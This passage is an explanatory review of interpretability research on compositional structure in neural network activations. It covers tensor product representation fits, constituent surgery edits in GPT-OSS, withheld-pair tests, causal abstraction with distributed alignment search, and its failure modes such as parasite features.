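The most detailed scheme did best on all six tasks. With this scheme, the model's average performance dropped most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points. This suggests that a token's vector combines information about several words, and that the roles of those words depend on the task. However, this scheme also had the most roles in five of the tasks, and a scheme that used only word order did nearly as well on the language tasks.

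The arithmetic result concerns how the model represents the problem more than how it solves it. The formula adds a separate contribution from each number, and no such sum can store their product. If *g*(*a*) + *k*(*b*) always equalled *ab*, then 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 would equal 1 × 2 + 2 × 1, but the first is 5 and the second is 4. The formula can supply the numbers and their positions, but the model has to do the multiplication itself, which it can do at the tokens it generates afterwards, whose vectors the formula does not replace.

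The inputs were also much simpler than ordinary text. The researchers generated them from templates and, in the language tasks, used words that GPT-OSS treats as single tokens. They also wrote rules for each task that assigned every token its role. Nobody has such rules for an arbitrary web page or conversation, so the results don't show that the same formula would work there.

### Deriving four methods from one formula

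Once researchers have fitted a formula, they can use it to predict what other interpretability methods will find. Zhang and McCoy did this for additive analogies, linear probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and activation patching, which copies an activation from one input into the network's processing of another. They used small recurrent networks and language models, along with embedding models, which convert a text into one vector. The language inputs were sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs.

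For analogies, the formula gives the offset directly. Replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject should add

*W*((*f*(linguist) − *f*(actor)) ⊗ *r*(subject)).

Offsets computed this way found the right sentence at least as often as offsets between real activations.

To build a probe for the subject, Zhang and McCoy subtracted *b* from the activation and approximately reversed *W* to recover the table of products. They then unbound the subject and compared the result with each filler vector. In EmbeddingGemma, an embedding model, this probe identified every subject correctly, while an ordinary trained probe reached 99.8%. In ModernBERT, another embedding model, it reached 89.6%, compared with 99.3% for the trained probe.

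The constructed probes also tended to fail where trained ones failed. In one type of recurrent network that reversed lists of numbers, a trained probe identified the first number only 58.7% of the time, and a constructed one 57.3%. Yet the network reversed every test list correctly, and got 99.96% right when its decoder received the formula's vectors. The decoder is nonlinear and can separate overlapping contributions that a linear probe can't, so a linear probe's low accuracy doesn't show that the formula is wrong.

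The constructed SAE had 159 features, one for each word in each role. Zhang and McCoy measured how often a feature was more active in a sentence that contained its word in the right role than in one that didn't. The figure was between 95% and nearly 100% for the constructed SAEs, and between 73% and 98% for standard SAEs. But the standard SAEs had to learn their features without a predefined list of words and roles.

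Zhang and McCoy gave three language models prompts such as "the actor will see the chef. the chef will be seen by the". Patching in an activation from a prompt about a linguist can make the model answer "linguist" instead of "actor". The researchers also computed the change in activation from the formula, without running the second prompt. The computed change had almost the same effects as patching at every layer and token, with correlations above 0.999.

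The four derivations show that one description can account for results that researchers usually report separately. They are weaker evidence that the networks reuse a word's code across roles. Zhang and McCoy suggest that probes for different roles may rely on shared filler codes, because the constructed probes use the same filler vectors for every role. But their formulas for the language and embedding models were large enough to store unrelated pair features, and all four derivations would also work with such features.

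An SAE built from a TPR has separate features for "actor" as subject and "actor" as object, even if the network computes both from one code for "actor". Finding such features in a learned SAE is therefore not evidence that the network stores each word-role pair separately.

### Substitution accuracy and variance explained

Zhang and McCoy report a second measure of fit, the proportion of variance explained, or *R*². It compares the formula's squared error with the error from always predicting the average activation:

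*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the formula) / (squared error of the average)

A perfect formula scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0.

*R*² and substitution accuracy can disagree. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 and indicates which of two animals is the subject. The second is 2 or −2 and has no effect on the output. If all four combinations are equally common, the variances are 1 and 4. A formula that gets the first number right and always predicts 0 for the second has an *R*² of only 0.2, but its substitution accuracy is 100%. A formula that gets the second number right and always predicts 0 for the first has an *R*² of 0.8, but its substitution accuracy is no better than chance.

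A milder version of this happened in a recurrent network that reversed lists, where substitution accuracy was 100% but *R*² was 0.83. For the full stops of simple sentences, *R*² was 0.64 in OLMo 2 13B, 0.71 in Qwen3-8B and 0.74 in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with at least 0.90 in the embedding models. McCoy and colleagues had achieved perfect substitution accuracy on similar sentences, including in OLMo 2 and GPT-OSS. A formula can therefore preserve all the words and their roles but miss roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in the activations.

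Zhang and McCoy suggest that *R*² was lower in the language models because they aren't trained specifically to represent the sentence at the full stop. Only three words vary from one sentence to the next, and the same sentence always gives the same activation. The formula had enough dimensions to give each word in each role any vector. So unless the fitting was poor, the unexplained variation must come from combinations of words, such as an effect that "actor" has only when the object is "chef".

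An SAE built from the formula can adjust the strength of each feature for each sentence. It explained 98 to 99% of the variance in the same three models. Most of the variance the formula didn't explain therefore seems to lie along directions already in the formula, with strengths that vary with the rest of the sentence. This evidence is only suggestive, because the SAE can also activate features for words that the sentence doesn't contain.

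### Why the decoder did better without the real activations

In the experiments on complex sentences, the added decoders often did better with the formula's vectors than with the real activations. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reproduced 71% of sentences from the real activations and 96% from the formula's vectors, even though it had been trained only on real activations.

McCoy and colleagues explain this by supposing that the real vectors follow the formula only approximately. The decoder learns to rely on the regular part of the vectors, but the irregular part sometimes causes mistakes. Fitting the formula to 200,000 training sentences averages out most of the irregularities, so the formula gives the decoder a cleaner version of the regular part.

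McCoy and colleagues take this as support for limitivism, a position Smolensky proposed in 1988. It lies between two older views of how neural networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists hold that symbolic descriptions are at best rough and that theories of the mind can do without them. Implementationalists hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by being one internally. Limitivists hold that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but match them only approximately in practice. McCoy and colleagues leave open what the limit is, which could be unlimited training, unlimited size or the absence of noise.

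The jump from 0.71 to 0.96 is good evidence that the decoder relies on an approximately additive code, but weaker evidence that the code is symbolic. The formula is given the correct words and positions, so if the real activation encodes the seventh word imprecisely, the formula corrects it. A noisy list of unrelated pair features would benefit in the same way, because averaging would also reduce the noise in each pair's vector.

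The irregularities may also be useful to the network. McCoy and colleagues suggest that departures from exact symbols could help a model combine strict rules with the less exact, statistical patterns of language. The low *R*² in the simple sentences fits this idea, since a part of the activation that depends on particular combinations of words could reflect how plausible the event is or what is likely to come next. The GPT-OSS experiments can't settle the question, because a short conventional program could solve all six tasks. If the irregular part matters for tone or plausibility, removing it would do little harm on those tasks but more on ordinary prose.

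## Evidence from combinations withheld from the analysis

A large enough formula can fit even arbitrary pair features, so predicting pairs left out of the fit is a better test of systematic binding. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to inputs in which certain pairs never occurred, such as C in third place in a list of letters, then used it to construct activations for inputs that contained those pairs.

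The analysis excluded these pairs, but the network's training included them. They therefore test whether the network's code for C in third place follows from its codes for C in other places and for other letters in third place. They don't test whether the network can handle new combinations, since it had learned from many lists with C in third place.

### Predicting a missing pair

Suppose the fit includes cats and dogs in both roles but birds only as subjects. With the role vectors from the earlier example, subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1), the pairs might contribute:

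cats-as-subject = (1, 0, 0, 0)

dogs-as-subject = (0, 0, 1, 0)

birds-as-subject = (1, 0, 1, 0)

cats-as-object = (1, 1, 0, 0)

dogs-as-object = (0, 0, 1, 1)

Here birds-as-subject is the sum of cats-as-subject and dogs-as-subject. If the network binds systematically, birds-as-object should likewise be the sum of cats-as-object and dogs-as-object, which is (1, 1, 1, 1). If the network instead uses arbitrary pair features, birds-as-object could be any vector.

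The prediction works only because the three animals share two dimensions. A formula that gave birds a dimension of their own would have nothing to link them to cats and dogs, and the fit would never adjust the column of *W* for birds-as-object. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty for every dimension that the formula uses:

penalty = λ × sum over dimensions of √(sum of the squares of all fillers' values on that dimension)

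A corresponding term covers the roles. The penalty sets whole dimensions to zero instead of shrinking every value a little, and λ controls the penalty's strength. The researchers chose λ using some of the withheld pairs and kept the rest for the final test.

### What guessing would achieve

Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the fit never included A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. The formula can place M, Q and W, which leaves three letters and three empty places. Without a general rule for binding, no strategy can do better than filling those places at random. Only one of the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill them is right, so the chance of getting the whole list right is 1/6. With *n* withheld pairs, the chance is 1/*n*!, which is 100% for one pair, 50% for two, 17% for three, 4% for four and 0.8% for five.

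This baseline is generous because it assumes the formula still identifies the letters in the list. Guessing the three letters as well would succeed once in 17,576 attempts on average. A test with a single withheld pair proves nothing, since the last letter can be placed by elimination.

McCoy and colleagues calibrated the test on networks whose codes they had chosen. Some encoders computed a TPR, and others used the random pair vectors described earlier. The researchers trained only the decoders, because training the encoders might have pushed even the random vectors towards a regular pattern. The decoders learned to copy lists with over 99% accuracy. On withheld pairs, the formula worked for the networks with TPR encoders but failed completely for those with random pair vectors.

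### Results with and without the penalty

In trained networks, the outcome often depended on the penalty. These are accuracies on the withheld pairs that the researchers used to choose λ:

| Network and task | Withheld pairs per input | Baseline | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, copying | 2 | 50% | 77% | 98% |
| Bottleneck transformer, interleaving | 2 | 50% | 54% | 97% |
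| Gemma 3, full stop | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1, full stop | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS, passives | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 8% | 43% |

The full stops are the most instructive case because, without the penalty, the formula probably stored each pair separately. An analysis without the penalty would have found no sign of systematic binding in the same activations. The penalty can't produce the success by itself, since it can't add a regularity that the network's vectors lack.

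The final test used different pairs. In the networks trained on letter lists, average accuracy stayed well above the baseline as the number of withheld pairs rose to four, for every architecture and task but one. Some results varied widely between runs. The formula also did far better than guessing for the full stops of all seven language models, both after lists of five nouns and after sentences with two clauses, except in some first-layer cases, where it scored at or below the baseline. For GPT-OSS, the formula clearly beat the baseline on five of the six tasks.

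For the language models, the researchers used fixed sentence patterns to ensure that a withheld pair was absent. Suppose "doctor" never occurs as a subject but does occur in another phrase at the same place in the sentence. If the network partly tracks word order, that phrase could give the formula information about the missing pair. Fixed patterns prevent this, but they cover a narrower range of inputs than the earlier fits did.

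### The two exceptions

The exception among the letter networks was the ordinary transformer trained to interleave lists. Its score is puzzling because the formula was perfect on the pairs used for tuning, which involved B and E, but did poorly on the test pairs, which involved A, C, D and F. The network's code can't be completely irregular if the formula predicted two letters without error. The researchers applied no penalty to this network because the tuning score was already perfect, but a penalty might have helped with the other four letters.

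Arithmetic is the more serious exception. The formula's 43% in the table is below the baseline, and even that baseline is too low for this task, because swapping the two factors of a product doesn't change the answer. However, McCoy and colleagues had less to fit the formula to, because they withheld three of the nine non-zero digits from each position, compared with 20 of 300 nouns in the lists. Pair features are also more plausible for digits than for nouns, since there are so few digits that each must appear in every position very often in a language model's training data. The result is compatible with systematic binding that the formula failed to recover, but there is no positive evidence of such binding for arithmetic.

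### What a pass leaves open

Passing the test shows that a network's code is regular over the sampled inputs, but not that the network uses the regularity. At the full stops, the researchers fed the formula's vectors to a decoder they had added. In the letter networks and GPT-OSS, the network's own later layers processed the vectors and produced the right answers, so those layers can at least use a vector built by a general rule. But they had been trained on all the pairs. They could have learned a separate response to each pair, and would then respond correctly to the formula's vector simply because it was close to the real one.

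The test also does not show how the regularity arose. This matters because networks have often done poorly on combinations missing from their own training. In an experiment by Kim and Linzen, cited by McCoy and colleagues, networks learned to translate sentences into descriptions of their meaning. When "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it was an object, which is surprising if they bind words to roles by a general rule.

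McCoy and colleagues suggest an explanation based on word2vec, a 2013 model that gives each word a vector. Its vectors approximately satisfy king − man + woman = queen, but the model is only a lookup table, and nothing in its design requires related words to have related vectors. The pattern comes from training, so if "queen" were missing from the training text, its vector could not have moved to where the analogy predicts. A network might likewise develop regular codes for the filler-role pairs in its training data and have no sensible code for other pairs. Such a network would pass a test on pairs withheld only from the analysis, but fail on pairs missing from its training data.

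McCoy and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment. Most networks compute the code for a sentence with weights that many sentences share, so they have more opportunity than a lookup table to extend a pattern. To check whether a network does so, one could withhold a pair from its training as well as from the fit, then compare its activation for that pair with the formula's prediction.

### When the fault lies in later layers

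A network can also have a good code for a new combination and misread it. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed models that learn only a final weighted sum on top of fixed, compositional representations. For an input with two parts, such as a colour and a shape, they proved that the answer always has the form

answer = *g*₁(colour) + *g*₂(shape) + *g*₁₂(colour, shape),

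where the last term exists only for combinations in the training data. Suppose the right answer for a blue square is 22, and that training has assigned nine tenths of every answer to the parts and one tenth to the combination. The model then answers every training question correctly but gives 19.8 for a blue square it has never met. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak, and their theory also captured the behaviour of several kinds of deep image network.

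In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave networks separate codes for a horizontal and a vertical coordinate and trained them to draw a blurred spot at that point. Training included every value of each coordinate but no points in a central square. When asked for a spot in the square, the networks drew several spots at once, superimposing images they had memorised. The later layers had mixed the two coordinates together, even though the input encoded them separately.

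*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) similarly found that modified transformers inferred the correct hidden variables of a task from examples but predicted no better than ordinary transformers. Replacing the part that made the predictions with a known correct function often improved results on unfamiliar inputs.

Networks can still generalize to withheld combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained plain feedforward networks on tasks that each combined up to three of 16 components. With large enough networks and enough training tasks, predictions on withheld combinations explained 95 to 100% of the variance, provided that the training tasks covered the components well. A linear decoder could also recover the components from the activations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual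 Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image networks' accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations, but that a wider range of classes improved it even when the amount of data stayed the same.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that if a model meets three requirements on how it should generalise, its vectors must be sums of one component per concept, with the components for different concepts at right angles. CLIP and two other families of image model partly have this structure, and the models with more of it generalise better. Together with the failures above, this suggests that a regular code is necessary but not sufficient for handling new combinations.

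### Recombining without composing

The strongest recent case against systematicity in networks comes from a behavioural study by Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. It builds on work by Lake and Baroni, who used meta-learning to train a transformer on thousands of small invented languages, each with its own rules, so that it would learn to work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. Many researchers took its success as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues repeated the training with a transformer and a recurrent network and examined what the networks could do.

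In each language, made-up words stand for colours or for functions that repeat and rearrange other words. A network gets 14 translated phrases and must translate new ones into sequences of colours without changing its weights. On the standard benchmark, the transformer got 95.2% of new phrases right and the recurrent network 87.8%. But of the benchmark's 200 languages, 178 used a set of rule forms that had occurred together in training, and only one contained a form that had never occurred in training. High scores therefore showed mainly that the networks could put new words into familiar patterns.

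The most informative experiment used one function, *f*, that reverses its arguments and another, *g*, that keeps their order. The examples demonstrated both functions and the two-step combinations *fg* and *gf*. The transformer translated three-step phrases of the form *fff* perfectly but got every *fgf* phrase wrong, and about 80% of its answers to the *fgf* phrases were what *fff* would have given. When the researchers tested it on the inner and outer steps of the same phrases separately, it got both right 98.8% of the time. For *gfg* phrases, it always got both steps right but got the whole phrase right only 2.6% of the time. These phrases were no longer than those in training and used familiar kinds of rule.

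The transformer was 95% accurate on new pairings of familiar rule parts, and the recurrent network was 89% accurate. Accuracy fell to between 13 and 45% when a rule broke a pattern that had held throughout training, for example by putting the function word in an unusual place. The examples demonstrated these rules just as often. In some of these cases the transformer couldn't reliably reproduce even the examples, so its errors were not always failures to transfer the rule.

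Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the networks recombine familiar structures without abstracting the rules, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge remains open. They argue that a symbol system that can apply *f* to *g* and *g* to *f* is guaranteed to be able to apply *f* to the result of *gf*, whereas these networks would have to be trained on that combination too. McCoy and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because every pair they withheld from the formula was available to the network in training. The results do count against the stronger view that a network without built-in symbols can't have structured representations at all.

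The two studies also concern different parts of the process. The withheld-pair test is about how a network encodes its input, whereas the errors on *fgf* could arise later, when the network applies the rules. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer by Kobayashi and others that failed in this way. Its activations contained the right hidden variables for unfamiliar tasks, but it solved those tasks only after the researchers added a component that took the variables as explicit input. Willkomm and colleagues did not examine activations, although they rank a grammar recovered from a network's internal states as the strongest evidence of compositional ability. Their transformer was also tiny, with three layers in each half and vectors of 128 numbers, so its failures are weak evidence about large language models. Fitting the formula to its encodings of *fgf* would help show whether the mistake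 is already in the representation or arises later.

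## Evidence from editing one part of a representation

A network can carry information in its activations without using it, as CLIP did when comparing images with captions. Replacing a whole activation with a formula's output avoids this problem, but a network could respond correctly to the whole vector without responding separately to its parts. To test whether it responds to the parts separately, researchers change one part, such as the filler of one role, and check whether the output changes as it would if the corresponding part of the input had changed.

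### Constituent surgery

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, introduced a method for making such edits, which they called constituent surgery. It relies on the fact that a TPR is a sum with one term for each filler in its role. Let *t*(Z, third) be the vector that a fitted formula gives for Z in third place. To turn Q M Z into Q M U, one proceeds as follows:

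1. Run the network on Q M Z and save its activation.
2. Subtract *t*(Z, third).
3. Add *t*(U, third).
4. Give the result to the rest of the network and check whether the output is right for Q M U.

The edit usually changes every number in the vector, but it preserves any difference between the real activation and the formula's output. For example, the earlier TPR for "cats chase dogs" was (1, 0, 1, 1), but the network's real activation might be (1.2, 0, 1, 0.9). Changing the subject to "dogs" means subtracting (1, 0, 0, 0) and adding (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives (0.2, 0, 2, 0.9). The exact TPR for "dogs chase dogs" is (0, 0, 2, 1), so the discrepancies of 0.2 and −0.1 remain. If later layers used them as information about cats, the output could be wrong. Replacing the whole activation would have removed these discrepancies.

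Soulos and colleagues tried the method on a recurrent network that carried out SCAN commands with 98.5% accuracy. The best role scheme they designed by hand had a substitution accuracy of only 44%, so they trained a second network to assign the roles, which raised the accuracy to 95%. They then interpreted the learned roles. One role occurred only with the word "and", another only in commands containing "after", and most of the others marked a word's position within its part of the command. Rules they wrote by hand predicted every role correctly for 98.7% of test commands.

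Using these roles, the researchers could change "jump opposite left" into "jump around left" inside the network, and its output changed from two left turns and a jump to a series of alternating turns and jumps. The edits remained accurate even after several in a row on the same vector. The researchers did not edit "and" or "after", because changing either word alters the roles of many others.

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues applied constituent surgery to their letter networks and to seven language models' activations at full stops. It worked almost perfectly on the letter networks. On the language models, it worked nearly as well as the decoders did on unedited activations. The researchers had added those decoders to the models, so their edits to GPT-OSS are better evidence about a language model's own processing.

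### Changing a number in GPT-OSS

Suppose GPT-OSS has to calculate −2 + 3 × −4. The answer is −2 − 12 = −14. If the 3 were an 8, the answer would be −2 − 32 = −34. The aim is to make the model answer −34 without changing the text it receives.

Changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 requires editing more than one vector, because in McCoy and colleagues' best-fitting formula, each token's vector encodes all the earlier tokens as well as the token itself. The vectors for −, 2 and + stay the same because they come before the 3. The vectors for 3, ×, − and 4 need editing, as do those for the formatting tokens that follow. Each edit subtracts the encoding of 3 and adds that of 8, using a different role for each token, such as "second number, as represented at the multiplication sign". The formula also differs from layer to layer, so with 25 layers, the four edited tokens in the expression alone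 require 100 edits.

Edits of this type produced the intended answer 97.8% of the time. The formula can't supply the product, −32, so the model has to compute it from the edited number.

McCoy and colleagues made 31 types of edit across the six tasks, with 100 test cases for each type. The average accuracy was 0.903. These are some of the results:

| Edit | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
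| Replace a number in a calculation | Filler | 0.978 |
| Replace a letter in a Python list | Filler | 0.99 |
| Change how many times a program repeats a list | Filler | 1.00 |
| Change which function a program calls | Filler | 0.95 |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | Role | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | Role | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | Role | 0.980 |
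| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | Role | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | Role | 0.958 |

Most of these are above the average, so some of the other edits must have worked less well. McCoy and colleagues see the errors as a sign that the model's internal symbols are only approximate. But an imprecise formula or a poor choice of roles would also cause errors, even in a network with exact symbols.

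### Moving a word to a new role

The role edits are more interesting because they rearrange a sentence without changing its words. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the economists had been polite. In the task of putting sentences into the present tense, moving a relative clause sometimes meant that a verb in the clause had to change from singular to plural to agree with its new noun. The model usually made that change too.

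The original transformer added a vector for each position to its input, so an edit to that model might alter a position code its designers built in. GPT-OSS has no such vectors and uses position only when attention compares tokens, so any position code in its activations must have come from training.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the token they wanted to change and left its traces in later tokens unchanged. Filler edits still worked almost as well, but role edits became much less accurate. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at its own token, while its place in the structure is spread over many tokens. One possible reason is that the model can retrieve a word from its own token when outputting it, but computes how words relate to one another at the later tokens. Whatever the reason, a search for sentence structure in any single vector of GPT-OSS could miss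 much of it.

A formula based only on word order had fitted GPT-OSS nearly as well as one based on grammar, so the role edits might have worked by moving words to new places in a line. To check this, McCoy and colleagues made pairs of edits that are identical in terms of word order but different in terms of grammar:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
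- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both edits, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth. But in the first it moves from a phrase modifying the subject into the object, and in the second it moves from the object into a phrase modifying the object. If only word order mattered, the vectors computed for one edit should work on the other sentence.

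The swapped edits mostly failed. Across eight versions of the test, edits applied to the sentence they were meant for succeeded 94 to 100% of the time. Swapped edits succeeded at most 7% of the time when the sentences contained prepositional phrases, and between 0 and 61% of the time when they contained relative clauses. Word order alone therefore can't explain the results, although the code for sentences with relative clauses may be partly linear.

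Like probes, these edits can't distinguish systematic binding from pair features. Even if each pair had its own vector, unrelated to the others, subtracting one and adding another would still move the adjective. A stricter test would use an edit to insert a pair that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula.

### Swapping variables between two inputs

Constituent surgery starts from a formula for the activations, whereas causal abstraction starts from an algorithm that the network might be carrying out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates causal abstraction with a version of the same-or-different task from animal psychology, in which the subject judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. A pair of circles matches a pair of stars because the objects within each pair are the same, and a circle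 and a square match a star and a moon because the objects within each pair are different.

One algorithm for this task first computes whether the objects in the first pair are alike, then does the same for the second pair, and answers "yes" if the two results agree. A network that gives the right answers might work in this way or in some other way. To find out, researchers use an interchange intervention:

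1. Run the network on a base input, here two circles and two stars. The answer is "yes".
2. Run it on a source input, here a circle with a square and a star with a moon. The answer is again "yes".
3. Take the part of the source activation that supposedly records whether the first pair is alike, and copy it into the base activation.
4. Let the network continue from there.

In the algorithm, the first pair now counts as different and the second as alike, so the answer should be "no". Since both original answers were "yes", the network can't produce this answer by copying either of them. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

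The right part to copy is hard to find because it need not be a set of neurons. Suppose that two neurons together encode two variables, *u* and *v*, each of which is 1 or −1, as the list (*u* + *v*, *u* − *v*). For a base input with *u* = 1 and *v* = 1, the activation is (2, 0). For a source input with *u* = −1 and *v* = −1, it is (−2, 0). Copying the first neuron from the source to the base produces (−2, 0), which changes both variables. However, half the sum of the two numbers in an activation is *u*, and half their difference is *v*. Converting both activations to this form, copying only *u*, and converting back gives (0, −2), the correct code for *u* = −1 and *v* = 1.

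Apart from its scale, this conversion is a rotation (with a reflection). Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a suitable rotation. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the rotation so that swapping a chosen number of rotated coordinates makes the network give the algorithm's answers as often as possible. In the task with two pairs of objects, an earlier study by Geiger and others had found no set of neurons that corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but DAS found a rotation that revealed the variables.

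During training, DAS searches directly for edits that have the desired effect on the output. Constituent surgery instead uses a formula fitted only to the activations, and researchers test its effect on the output only after fitting it.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map from activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any such map is allowed, almost any network matches any algorithm. The proof requires that the network solves the task and is large enough for its layers to follow the order of the algorithm's steps. The set of inputs must also be countable, which is true of all finite texts. The two most important conditions are that different inputs always have different activations, and that each layer has some activation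 that produces each possible answer.

Given those two conditions, the map can work like a lookup table. It can identify each input from its activation and assign each swapped combination of coordinates to an activation that makes the network output the answer the algorithm requires. The map then does all of the algorithm's computation. This is a mathematical version of the philosophical objection that anything can be isomorphic to anything if the relations are arbitrary.

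The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange interventions worked perfectly even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a small network for the task with two pairs of objects, the interventions worked more than 80% of the time before any training.

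Every kind of map stayed near 50% on a deliberately odd algorithm that only copied the first object and then computed the answer in one step. The researchers attributed this to the map's limited size. More importantly, the non-linear map failed when the test sentences about giving used names that had not occurred in training. Testing on new fillers is therefore one way to detect a map that has memorised its answers.

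Restricting the map to rotations, or to linear maps more generally, blocks the proof. A linear map applies the same matrix to every activation, so it can't choose separately where each one goes, at least when there are many more inputs than dimensions. The restriction also has some independent support. Each layer of a network begins with weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use any information that a linear map can isolate. Geiger and colleagues list linear codes that researchers have found for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax, among other things. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, linear maps worked poorly early in training and improved roughly in step with the model's performance, as one would expect if the maps measured something the model had learned.

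Sutter and colleagues find this pattern suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the features are linear. The test then depends on the assumption that the features are linear, which it can't establish by itself.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that even linear maps can pass the test for the wrong reason. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Yet a linear map can make it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

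Here is a simple version. Let *g* be the gender neuron, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let *n* be a direction that really does control the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive ones for "are". Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Now describe each activation by the two coordinates *g* and *n* − *g*:

the man: (−1, 0)

the woman: (1, −2)

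Copying the first coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, 0). Converting this back gives *g* = 1 and *n* = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model now writes "are". The swap turned a difference in gender into a change along the direction for number, although the model never connects the two. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

They produced this effect in a real model, Pythia 1B, without adding a neuron. They then found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, where the proposed variable was plausible. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to more than 9, so a 1 is carried to the tens. An intervention that turns off the carry should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one. However, deleting the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%,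 while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model's addition seems to depend very little on the supposed carry variable, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The geometry supported the same conclusion. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output in both parasitic cases, but the two directions lined up for ordinary subject-verb agreement. High accuracy under interventions is therefore more convincing when deleting the feature also impairs the model's performance and when the inputs already lie where we would expect from their outputs. Constituent surgery is less exposed to this problem because fitting its formula does not involve searching for a direction that happens to control the answer.

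### Storing position as size

Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that Csordás and others trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. In the networks' activations, the direction of a symbol's vector encoded which symbol it was, and the vector's size encoded the symbol's position, so the networks didn't use a separate direction for each position. The researchers called these codes onion representations.

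Suppose that A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), and that the first, second and third positions multiply a symbol's vector by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Then

A B A: (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

B A A: (0, 1) + (0.1, 0) + (0.01, 0) = (0.11, 1)

A decoder can recover the order by identifying the largest term, subtracting it and repeating with the next. But no direction corresponds to the second position. The first number in the code for A B A encodes both the first A and the last, so a rotation can't isolate either one. DAS with linear maps would therefore miss a structure that the network uses.

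Constituent surgery can still work on such a code. Subtracting (0, 0.1) and adding (0.1, 0) turns the code for A B A into (1.11, 0), the correct code for A A A. This works because the code is a sum of terms, even though the roles don't have separate subspaces. This idealised code is a TPR whose role vectors are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which are linearly dependent, so exact linear unbinding is impossible. A failed rotation, like a failed linear probe, is therefore weak evidence against structure.

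It isn't clear how much this matters for large models. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model in which a variable that affects behaviour had a non-linear code. They did not count features that need several dimensions as non-linear, since a rotation can still separate those from the rest of the vector. A year later, Sutter and colleagues wrote that evidence for non-linear codes in neural networks was growing.

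### Looking for separate subroutines in the weights

A network's computation can also have parts. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) edited weights instead of activations to test whether networks split a task into subroutines, a property they called structural compositionality. In one task, a network was given four images and had to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape was inside another and touching it. The fourth image broke one of these two conditions. The network might check each condition separately or compare each image with a memorised example of the whole arrangement.

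After training a network on the task, the researchers froze its weights and searched for a small subset that could handle the "inside" condition alone. To find it, they trained a mask that sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, with a penalty for each weight kept. If the network has separate subroutines, the subset should do better when the odd image breaks the "inside" condition than when it breaks the "touching" condition. Removing the subset from the full network should have the opposite effect.

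Removing the subset is more informative than testing it alone, because training a mask is a form of learning and may itself produce some of the subset's skill. Nobody trained the remaining weights to check for touching by themselves, so if they can still do it, the original network probably handled the two conditions at least partly separately.

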